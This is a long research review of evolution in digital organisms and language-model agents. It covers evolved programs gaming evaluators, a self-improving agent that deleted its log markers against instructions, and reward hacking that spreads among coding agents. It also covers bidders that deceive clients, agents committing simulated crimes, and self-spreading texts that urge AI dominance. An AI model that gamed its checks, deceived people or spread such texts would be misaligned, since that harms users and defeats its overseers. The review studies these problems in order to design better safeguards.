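In an earlier experiment with the same ancestor, Hintze drew parents in proportion to 1/C, so organisms that used less compute for training were more likely to reproduce. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

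To expect 99 of 100 draws against 99 competitors that all use the same amount of training resources, an organism must use about 1/9,800 as much as each of them. Using less is a far smaller advantage under the budget rule, where even an organism that used no resources for training would have only 40 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24. In a population of 99 ancestors and one such mutant, the mutant's offspring would fill about two of the next 100 places, and its line would end there without ending the others.

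The mutant was an exploit, because the rule used training that used few resources as a stand-in for reproductive success and included no test of whether the offspring could reproduce. It was not a parasite, because it used no other organism's code or energy. Nor was it a cheater, since the organisms did not cooperate and it displaced them only by winning more draws.

Sims's falling creatures could keep exploiting their score because his program copied them. Hintze's organisms had to copy themselves, so the mutant's success lasted only one generation, but by then it had displaced nearly everything else.

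A better score can reward low cost without favoring sterile organisms. In another experiment, which followed single lineages, Hintze used A²/C, where A is the fraction of an organism's offspring that are viable and C is cost. A sterile organism scores zero however low its cost. Under this score, one lineage cut the cost of a copy more than 20,000-fold and could still reproduce.

Features that a score left out could still deteriorate. Hintze selected another lineage only for skill at a simple task, and after 107 steps it performed the task perfectly. Early in that run, a mutation had doubled the resources needed for copying, which the score no longer took into account.

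### Populations that switched off mutation

Hintze also tried using a model's weights as its genome. The model wrote a program that copied its weights into a child and changed a few of them at random. Models were scored on a task in which a controller had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates.

At the highest mutation rate, which changed one weight in 10,000, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve survived because they stopped mutating. In all twelve, changes to two characters had turned the line of code that changes the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so every child was an exact copy of its parent.

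A model that does not mutate has no children with new lethal mutations. If a mutating model loses a sixth of its children to such mutations, a non-mutating one leaves 20 per cent more viable children. Hintze's score gave the same advantage for handling one more of the task's 80 trials correctly. The non-mutating model benefits immediately, even though its descendants later miss out on improvements.

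Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent. All 80 further populations died out, either from harmful mutations or because too few children differed from their parents. The ancestor had 10,761 weights, so even at the highest mutation rate about 34 per cent of its children would have no mutations by chance. At the lowest rate, three weights in a million, about 97 per cent would have none. Each generation would then have about a 4 per cent chance that all 100 children were identical to their parents, which would end the population. Even if every mutation were harmless, the population would die out after about 25 generations on average. The penalty therefore removed many organisms whose mutation step worked.

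The models that stopped mutating were not parasites, because each copied itself with its own program. They also gained nothing from other models' mutations, because a useful mutation in these populations benefits only the descendants of the model in which it arises. If models could copy improvements from one another, non-mutating models could benefit from a shared search for improvements without contributing to it, and one might then call them cheaters.

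Whether exact copying was an exploit depends on what the experimenter wanted. Someone trying to breed ever better controllers would have reason to call it one. Hintze, however, was testing whether such models would keep adapting. Hintze had let them control the mutation step and expected selection to favour exact copying, so the loss of mutation was a finding of that experiment.

Having the environment apply mutations, as Ray did in Tierra, would stop organisms from switching mutation off, but it would not have saved the populations that died from harmful mutations.

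### Why large models do not yet evolve this way

Hintze also tested Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, with 600 million weights. The model taught a child model from samples of its own text. After the child had trained on about a billion tokens, or pieces of words, most of its offspring genomes were viable. Its knowledge was much less complete. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-centre processor, its advantage over guessing on seven standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's advantage, although a straight line fits the data equally well.

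Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 such children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Qwen3-0.6B also could not have written its own genome. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 45 times as many weights.

A large model can avoid these drawbacks by copying its weight file, but then the copies don't vary. Hintze did not test combining the two methods, by having a model copy its weights and then train the copy further on an inherited text that varies. The experiments therefore show Darwinian evolution in very small models, but not in capable ones.

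### Informed and blind mutation

Language models are already common in engineering as sources of mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as a language model that introduces variation and an evaluator that scores the results. The evaluator is an explicit fitness function, and the programs it scores do not copy themselves.

An early experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single mutation could repair a short function with up to five bugs. With all five bugs present, random mutation failed in 100,000 attempts, while a model trained on programmers' edits sometimes succeeded. Random mutation has to make all the corrections at once. If each had an independent 1 in 20 chance, all five would occur together once in 3.2 million attempts on average. A model that can identify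 the function's purpose can make them all in one edit.

Informed rewriting can also reduce variety. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so selection played no part. They counted the different program structures that appeared, ignoring details such as whether an instruction said left or right. A typical chain of model rewrites visited about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for random replacement of parts of the program.

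The chains averaged 140 structures when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications" but only 1.7 when it asked for a small mutation. Models also differed. One stayed with a single structure in some runs and another reached 225, though Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once in that comparison. Repetition is therefore common but avoidable when a model is used for mutation. The study used a small, specialised programming language and did not measure what the programs did.

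More variety is useful only if enough of the variants work. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that evolves formulas to fit data, replacing the model's edits with random ones made the formulas less accurate, although the test covered only two data sets. In *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, more than a quarter of the mutations that models wrote improved a program. The 17 sampling errors in Hintze's first test were all lethal. The tasks are too different to compare the rates directly, but Hintze's result shows that a language model can also be a source of blind mutation. Its mutations are informed only when it is rewriting a program, not when it is miscopying one.

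### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used language models to evolve programs for Core War. In this game, programs called warriors share a circular memory, here of 8,000 cells. Tierra's programs could not overwrite one another, but warriors can, and each tries to be the last one running. The method works in rounds:

1. The first round starts with one warrior as the opponent.
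2. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual for the game's language and writes new warriors or rewrites existing ones.
3. The simulator scores each warrior in battles against the champions of all earlier rounds.
4. An archive keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many threads it starts and how much memory it uses. The model rewrites warriors from this archive.
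5. The best warrior becomes the round's champion and joins the opponents for the next round.

A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over 80,000 time steps, and the warriors still running at each step share that step's points. If one of two warriors crashes a quarter of the way through, it gets 0.25 points and the survivor gets 1.75. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating its opponents earlier.

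Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 rewriting steps per opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1 per cent of the human-written ones and beat or tied with 96.3 per cent. Individually, they beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7 per cent, and sampling eight attempts gave a set that together beat 22.1 per cent.

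The evolved warriors had 1,000 steps per opponent, while the comparison had at most eight attempts, so these figures do not show how much evolution contributed. The team also did not report a version with random mutation, so the experiment does not measure how much the model's knowledge helped.

The team then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. Later champions beat or tied a larger share of 317 human-written warriors. Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence in performance was weak and appeared only when the team combined many runs.

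Core War runs produced 77 per cent fewer circular contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when warriors faced up to ten previous champions than when they faced only the latest. Avida's parasites similarly made it harder for hosts to return to earlier tasks. In Core War, however, the old champions never changed, so only one side was evolving.

Some warriors copy themselves around the memory during a battle, but they are not replicators across rounds, because the search program decides which warriors to keep. The models found exploits in the simulator, and Kumar and colleagues had to modify it to handle cases such as numbers that grew extremely large.

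### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of model-written programs gaming their evaluator. The paper examines 600 runs in which GPT-5 mini evolved programs for five tasks, and compares the results with programs the model wrote independently, without seeing earlier ones. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored about five times as much as the best independent one, but it scheduled only three transactions, and the evaluator did not check that all 300 were there.

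Selection then multiplied the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates received the same score. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage of the search method behind the winning program fell from 5.06-fold to 1.02-fold.

The exploit produced the best program in only three of 120 runs on this task. But engineers usually run a search many times and keep the best result. If each run has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending with the exploit, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 40 runs will, and they will keep that run's program. When the team repeated the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs used the exploit. In two mathematical tasks whose evaluators checked the output properly, the team found no exploits in 240 runs.

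The audit was part of a broader test of whether evolution is worth the extra tokens it uses. Each rewriting step used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, because the model had to read earlier programs. When exploits were removed and both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent attempts by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. With Gemini the average advantage was 30 per cent, so the result depends on the model as well as the task. Independent attempts rarely come this close to blind evolution, because a random program seldom works at all.

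### Exploits that need understanding

Blind mutation could have found some of the exploits in model-written programs. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for discarding part of the data that a language model stores while reading a long text. One edit deleted the code that limited how much to keep, which a random deletion could also have done. The program then kept everything and got an artificially high score because the evaluator did not check the amount.

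Other exploits need several changes that fit together. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Random mutation would have to produce a working new type, redefine its length and use it in the right place before the score rose. A model can make all three changes in one edit, for the same reason it can repair five bugs at once.

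*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to evolve an agent that would stop falsely reporting that it had used tools. The evaluator used special markers in the agent's logs to detect false reports. One version removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and scored highly without solving the problem. Unlike a blind mutation process, a language model can read such an instruction, but the instruction did not prevent the exploit.

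Longer searches can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that agents improved their results on visible tests without improving on hidden ones 26.4 per cent of the time after 10 steps of optimisation and 57.8 per cent of the time after 100. This measure includes programs that merely overfitted the visible tests, so it does not show that agents deliberately gamed them.

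*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found the opposite trend in agents whose software evolved through repeated rewriting. Later versions exploited the evaluator less often on a kind of task that had not been used to select them. The experiment did not identify which rewrites caused the change.

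## Parasitism and cheating among interacting language-model agents

Agents that share messages, files or a marketplace can pick up bad behaviour from one another even if none reproduces. The spread can look like evolution, and some researchers call it that, but whether the word fits depends on how the behaviour became common.

### Selection, imitation and trained habit

There are three main possibilities:

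- Selection: agents that behave this way leave more descendants, which inherit the behaviour.
- Imitation: agents adopt the behaviour after seeing others do it.
- Trained habit: the model's training already disposes it to behave this way, and the situation brings the behaviour out.

Suppose 20 of 100 trading agents lie to customers. Lying gives them an advantage, so each liar leaves 1.5 successors on average and each honest agent leaves 0.875, which keeps the population at 100. If successors behave as their parents did, 30 of them lie. Ten of the 70 honest successors then start lying too, for a total of 40. Selection accounts for half of the increase from 20 to 40. The other half could be due to imitation, or those ten agents might have lied anyway when they met a difficult customer.

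An experimenter can measure selection by repeating the run with parents chosen at random, so that lying no longer affects who reproduces. They can separate imitation from habit by putting the same model in the same situation with no other agents to copy.

Habit is a serious rival explanation among language-model agents, though it was not in Tierra, where variation came from random errors. Najarro and colleagues describe a model's pretraining as a baseline that all generations of agents share. Two agents that run on the same model may therefore behave alike even if neither descends from the other or has seen the other act.

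Imitation can also be part of evolution. A text or a trick that agents copy from each other can be the replicator, even if the agents stay the same. This requires that copies inherit the differences between versions and that these differences affect how often agents copy each version.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for a client's contract. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which compared their statements with the facts.

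After a session of five rounds, a bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. The team tested six models in 50 scenarios. These are the results before and after the rewriting, for bidders whose original instructions did not mention deception:

| Model | Contests won | Sessions with at least one lie | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
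| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |

The bidders lied in at least 84 per cent of sessions before they revised anything, and revision added only 4 to 8 percentage points. Most of the deception therefore came from the models' training and the situation. Testing scenarios in which an honest bidder could meet all the client's demands would show how much the situation contributed.

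The rise in contests won is larger but harder to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those for contests in which each bidder sent a single message. There, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12 per cent, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. In multi-round debates, the two rates always add up to 100 per cent. If the contests were longer after the bidders revised their instructions, the change of format could explain much of the improvement.

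Ying and colleagues' experiment could not test their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Each bidder revised its instructions once, and no bidder inherited another's instructions. The bidders varied and some did better than others, but without reproduction neither liars nor honest bidders could displace the other.

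The paper also compares different kinds of advice, under instructions that permitted lying. With neutral advice, bidders made about 3.7 false claims per session. After advice not to lie, Gemini and Kimi made more than 5, and Gemini still won every contest. The paper interprets the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the advice failed to make these two models honest, so their results provide little evidence about how honest bidders would fare.

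A better test of learning would give some bidders false reports of who had won. If their lying increased as much as the other bidders' did, the increase would not be due to learning from success. To test for selection, the experimenter could give the winners' instructions to a new generation of bidders and compare the result with a run that passes on the instructions of randomly chosen bidders.

### Scarcity without offspring

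Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported that, according to a simulation's makers, agents committed crimes because they had time to "evolve distinct personality traits and behaviors". *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Five simulated towns, each with ten agents, ran for 15 days. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. They had tools for theft, violence and arson, but the rules forbade all three. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), nothing outside the shared rules made agents in such a world comply.

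The towns differed only in which models ran the agents. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, gives the number of crimes:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both had roughly 4.6 crimes per starting agent per day. Gemini's total was far higher because Grok's agents were all dead after about four days. Crime had no clear connection with survival. Of the two towns where everyone survived, one had the most crimes and the other had none, and the two where everyone died also had very different totals.

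Scarcity and death could have led to natural selection if the survivors had reproduced, but no town gained a new agent. The agents could vote to create one, and in the mixed town they approved a newcomer and wrote it a welcome letter, but it never appeared. Deaths may have changed the mixture of models in that town, but no agent passed its traits to a successor. So "evolve" in the makers' explanation can only mean that the agents changed over time.

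The single-model towns had the same rules and starting conditions, which suggests that the differences between them came from habits the models learned in training. The published figures come from one run of each town, but Akkil and colleagues ran each several times and saw the same broad outcomes.

The mixed town provides some evidence of imitation. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed one. They may have copied their neighbours, or they may have reacted to being robbed. Emergence AI does not present its observations as causal claims. Testing two more towns could separate these explanations. In one, Claude agents would see others steal but lose nothing themselves. In the other, they would lose as much energy as in the mixed town, but through accidents, with no thieves to copy.

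Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. But according to Emergence AI, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, so having fewer agents left to commit crimes may be enough to explain it.

The thieves were not parasites, because they did not use what they stole to reproduce.

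### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026) studied imitation much more directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments whose designs and predictions he fixed in advance. He gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. He instructed them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

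The study reports 20,111 agents from six commercial models, but it counts each agent once per round, and about four fifths of the total come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When that model's agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they worked in teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

The difference came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Much of the cheating therefore came from a tendency the agents already had, which the sentence triggered.

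In the teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams produced these cheats themselves, so agents working on problems that invited cheating were also more likely to see a teammate cheat.

In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by putting the cheats in the record himself. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

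An accepted cheat could affect an agent by signalling permission or by supplying a method. Vaid found support for both:

- When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The method was still visible, so the fall must come from the change in apparent permission.
- When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated. They had little reason to think cheating was allowed, but they had seen working code.
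- When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the effect therefore did not require a teammate's example.

Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

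The habit of cheating did not pass easily to new agents through notes, which are a plausible form of heritable material for agents. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

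### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work.

On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share reached only 12 per cent where the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent of the time for agents with none. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents counted cheated. So a visible cheat does not spread on every task, but two problems are too few to show how often one does spread.

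Some agents may also have cheated without copying anyone. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had seen no one cheat.

The agents in these networks did not reproduce, and the model's weights never changed. The experiment comes closer to meeting the conditions for evolution if the cheat is the replicator. Cheating and honest solutions competed for imitators, and cheating became more common over several rounds. But evidence of heredity is missing, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code and may have picked up only the general idea of cheating.

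A simple control would be to plant different cheats in different teams. In one team, the planted agent would write the expected answer into its program, and in another it would edit the test file. If the other agents mostly used the method they had seen, differences between cheats would be heritable. If they used either method regardless of which they had seen, the planted cheat would mainly have led them to treat cheating as permitted.

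By the definitions used for digital organisms, this behaviour is an exploit of a faulty test rather than cheating on cooperation, because the agents that passed the test took nothing from their teammates.

### Text that spreads from agent to agent

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a clearer replicator, a text that persuades agents to adopt an idea or perform an action and then to pass the text on. The agent is the host and, unlike a host in Tierra, it can refuse.

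In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. Researchers infected one agent by putting a text that promoted an idea in its system prompt, and allowed it only to send messages. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. Texts that called for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could contact only one teammate, few texts spread any further.

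The second setting tested longer chains:

1. An infected agent meets a new agent, and each has ten turns to act and exchange messages.
2. The system erases both agents' conversations but keeps their files.
3. A judge decides whether the new agent's files would lead it to spread the text.
4. If so, that agent goes on to meet other new agents.

The most important file was the one whose contents the system inserted into the agent's prompt each time the agent woke. For texts that asked agents to perform an action, 88 per cent of infected agents carried the text in this file, and they infected 55 per cent of the agents they met. The other 12 per cent carried it in ordinary files and infected only 17 per cent of the agents they met, usually because they never tried to pass it on. The average across both groups was about 50 per cent, so the number of infected agents would grow only if each met more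 than two uninfected agents on average.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost completely stopped the texts from spreading. An attempt to evolve texts that could overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5 went through 15 generations and more than 150 texts, but none spread beyond one new agent. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text from their files. Having a task to do also reduced the spread, mostly by distracting infected agents from passing the text on.

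These texts are parasites if they give the agent nothing useful in return. They use its memory and writing ability to copy themselves, and some agents in the programming project abandoned their work for these texts. A text that spread because it contained good advice would be a mutualist instead.

### How much selection improved the texts

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a search program to produce such texts. For the chains, the language model Kimi K2.5 wrote nine candidates. The program scored each one on how well it spread over two meetings, kept the best three and prompted the model for three rewrites of each. It repeated this cycle, usually for up to 14 generations. The process meets all three conditions for evolution, with an explicit fitness function and a search program that does the copying.

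Selection may have contributed less than the procedure suggests, because Kimi read transcripts of earlier attempts and revised the texts to correct their weaknesses. For one harmful action, the search failed to find a text that spread on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the team succeeded by having another model repeatedly revise a single text, without competing texts. A control could test the effect of selection by giving Kimi the same transcripts and number of rewrites but choosing the surviving texts at random.

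The mystical or science-fiction language in many of the evolved texts was mostly Kimi's trained habit rather than a product of selection. As a control, the team had Kimi write new texts without any selection, and 96 per cent of them mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99 per cent of the evolved ones. Talk of resonance and echoes appeared in 29 per cent of the new texts and 22 per cent of the evolved ones. The language may still have helped the texts spread, since removing it usually made them less infectious, especially the harmful ones.

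A second kind of selection could occur within the chains, without a score for the whole text. Agents reworded the text as they passed it on, so versions varied, and those that infected more agents had more carriers in the next round of meetings. This is implicit fitness, although the experimenters decided which agents met and a judge decided which were infected.

Many texts lost their original message in these chains but spread as well as before. One text promoting American dominance turned into a remark about the computers the agents ran on. Spiegelman's RNA molecules had similarly shrunk while still replicating. Texts containing instructions to copy them word for word kept their content longer.

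Papadopoulos and colleagues report some evidence that texts adapted over longer chains. To test whether selection was responsible, they could give every infected agent exactly one infected successor, however many agents it infected. Texts that spread better would then gain no extra share of the population. If texts became more infectious in ordinary chains but not in these, selection would be the likely cause.

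### Has a parasite arisen unprompted?

None of these studies shows a parasite arising unprompted in an evolving population of agents. The only clear parasites in them are the spreading texts, which the experimenters had a model write for that purpose.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such texts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts, removed a large spam campaign and searched the remaining 700,000. About 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, seemed to be attempts to start a self-spreading idea. In nearly every case, one account or a few produced most of the copies, and the spread ended soon after they stopped posting. In the most prominent case, seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted at matching intervals. A few other agents followed the instruction to repost, but there was no sign that anyone then copied from them.

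The search began with a list of suspicious phrases, so it could have missed a text that spread but contained no request to pass it on. It also covered only posts up to mid-March 2026.

The controlled experiments are weak evidence that parasites are unlikely, because they gave parasites almost no opportunity to evolve. The bidders, the townspeople and Vaid's programmers had no descendants. The market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated and the world of TerraLingua are better places to look for parasites, because their agents have offspring.

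A suspected parasite in such a population should also pass the test that identified 0045aaa in Tierra. The experimenter would place its lineage alone in a fresh copy of the world with the usual resources. If the lineage died out there but multiplied among other agents, it would depend on them. The experimenter would then have to check that it gave them nothing in return, since a useful trading partner could also die out alone.

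## Which design lessons carry over to populations of language-model agents

Designers of agent populations could borrow several practices from digital evolution, including the isolation test that identified Tierra's first parasite. Each practice worked because of certain facts about digital organisms, for example, that they could not understand a test or write a missing routine during their lifetime. Only some of these facts also hold for agents.

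### Permissions to read, run and write

Tierra's memory rules have close counterparts in agent populations:

| Permission | In Tierra | In an agent population | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Any program's code | Others' messages, files and tools | Copying others' work; texts that spread between agents |
| Run | Any program's code | Tools that other agents wrote | Living off others' tools |
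| Write | The program's own block and one for its offspring | The agent's own files, and sometimes shared notes or others' memory | Changing what other agents do or pass on |
| Reproduce | One offspring at a time, in free memory | Starting new agents, if the system allows it | Growth that no person has approved |

When one agent runs another's tool, it also matters whose budget the call uses. The parasite 0045aaa ran its host's code on its own processor, whereas Avida's parasites used their hosts' processor time. Agents could do either. If a shared tool is code that runs on the caller's budget, a call uses none of the budget of the tool's author. If the author's own model has to answer each call, a frequent caller could exhaust the author's budget. Deducting every call from the caller's budget prevents this kind of harm and still lets agents use each other's tools.

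Reading and running are harder to keep separate in language-model agents than in Tierra. A Tierran program could examine a neighbour's code without executing it, but a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Self-spreading texts move between agents this way, so letting an agent read messages carries some of the risk of letting it run them.

Many agent systems also restrict write access less than Tierra did. Najarro and colleagues describe the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, in which six agents kept their identity, memory and routines in text files that could change while the agents ran. The system repeatedly put these files back into the agents' prompts. Unsafe instructions spread from agent to agent. If such agents had offspring that inherited the files, anyone who could edit a file could alter a whole lineage.

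This lesson carries over, but agents need tighter settings than Tierra's programs did. Only the owner of an agent's memory should be able to write to it. Closing the shared library as well would stop agents from living off others' tools, but it would also stop them from building on one another's work. Designers of open-ended systems face the same dilemma. If agents could still read the tools, a ban on running them would achieve little, because an agent can write its own version of a tool it has read. The Tierra parasite 0045aaa could not replace its missing copy procedure this way.

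### Counting viable descendants

One of Hintze's populations died out because its selection rule rewarded training that used few resources, which favoured a sterile mutant. Hintze defines fitness as the mean number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. This standard is hard to meet for organisms that build their own offspring, because defective offspring usually fail to reproduce.

Fertility is not a useful standard in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. A program there copies the successful agents' prompts, and it can copy any prompt, however bad, so every agent counts as fertile. To apply the lesson to such populations, designers would have to judge a prompt by how well its descendants do instead.

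Suppose an agent earns 100 units by cheating its customers just before the program chooses parents, while an honest agent earns 80. The cheat's offspring trade under the same name, so customers avoid them and they earn 20 each. The honest agent's offspring earn 80. Ranking by the parents' earnings puts the cheat first, but averaging over two generations puts the honest agent first, by 80 to 60. However, each choice of parents then takes a generation longer.

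Selection does not preserve traits that don't affect reproduction, even when reproduction is measured well. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts in its genome, and its first model correctly answered questions about all of them. Selection acted only on how accurately and efficiently the lineage copied itself. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. A rule about honesty in an inherited prompt could be lost in the same way if agents reproduced equally well without it, and would be lost faster if they reproduced better without it. A designer can avoid this by having the system add the rule to every agent's prompt, in a part that agents neither inherit nor edit.

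A more powerful search does not help if the score is wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove this for a model in which each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions. In each generation, action a succeeds with probability p, and otherwise action b succeeds. Only members that chose the successful action reproduce. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction p of its members choose a. If a fraction f do so instead, the average logarithm of its growth per generation falls by

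R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.8, but the agents' evaluator has a target of 0.6. A lineage that starts at f = 0.5 typically grows about 18 per cent less per generation than it could. At f = 0.6, it still grows about 9 per cent less. Testing more variants gets the lineage to 0.6 sooner but no closer to 0.8. In this model, natural selection on actual outcomes can correct the error, though it may do so slowly.

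### Accounting for shared reward

Baum's rules for Hayek require a ledger that agents cannot alter and property that only one agent can own at a time. A population of language-model agents can easily have such a ledger. Exclusive ownership is harder, because much of what agents give one another is information. An agent that reads a good suggestion in a message receives it before any payment, and may use it without doing anything the system would record.

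Fees for using shared tools solve part of this problem but create new exploits. If users pay a tool's author one unit per call, the author could split the tool into five that users have to call in turn, and collect five units for the same work. Letting users choose among competing tools would limit this. Two agents could also call each other's tools a thousand times. If trades neither create nor destroy money, as Baum's rules require, neither agent profits, because each pays out as much as it receives. But both agents' revenue rises, so they would still benefit if the system chose parents by revenue instead of profit.

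Such schemes would have to arise by chance under blind mutation, but language-model agents can work them out from the rules and arrange them in messages. Accounting is therefore needed even more in populations of these agents. Baum's particular rules carry over only to work that one agent can hand to another as a whole. For other work, a language model could read the records and divide the reward according to each agent's contribution, but agents could then profit by persuading that model.

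### Testing agents in ordinary conditions

Ofria's Avida organisms could no longer recognise the test once its inputs resembled those in the population. Language-model agents can find other cues, such as an implausible story or files that are too tidy. Making a test resemble the agents' normal work is still worthwhile, but it gives weaker protection than it did in Avida.

Ofria's last fix, measuring organisms in the population itself, carries over better. If monitoring never stops, agents can't save their bad behaviour for unmonitored periods. But they may behave well only because they know they are always monitored, so the measurements would not show what they would do without monitoring.

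Monitoring the population also helps with rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people will have to judge complex evolved AI systems by their behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophes. If an agent fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. A population of 1,000 of these agents, each doing 100 tasks a day, would have about ten dangerous failures daily. Monitoring would catch them only after they had happened, so the population should not do work where one failure is a disaster.

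Tracking lineages of language-model agents requires more information than it did in Tierra. Ray's simulator saved a new genotype once it had reproduced twice and made at least one exact copy. Each record listed the genotype's immediate ancestor, the time it arose, the simulator's settings, and the number of instructions and errors in its first two reproductions. Ray could reconstruct the whole family tree from these records.

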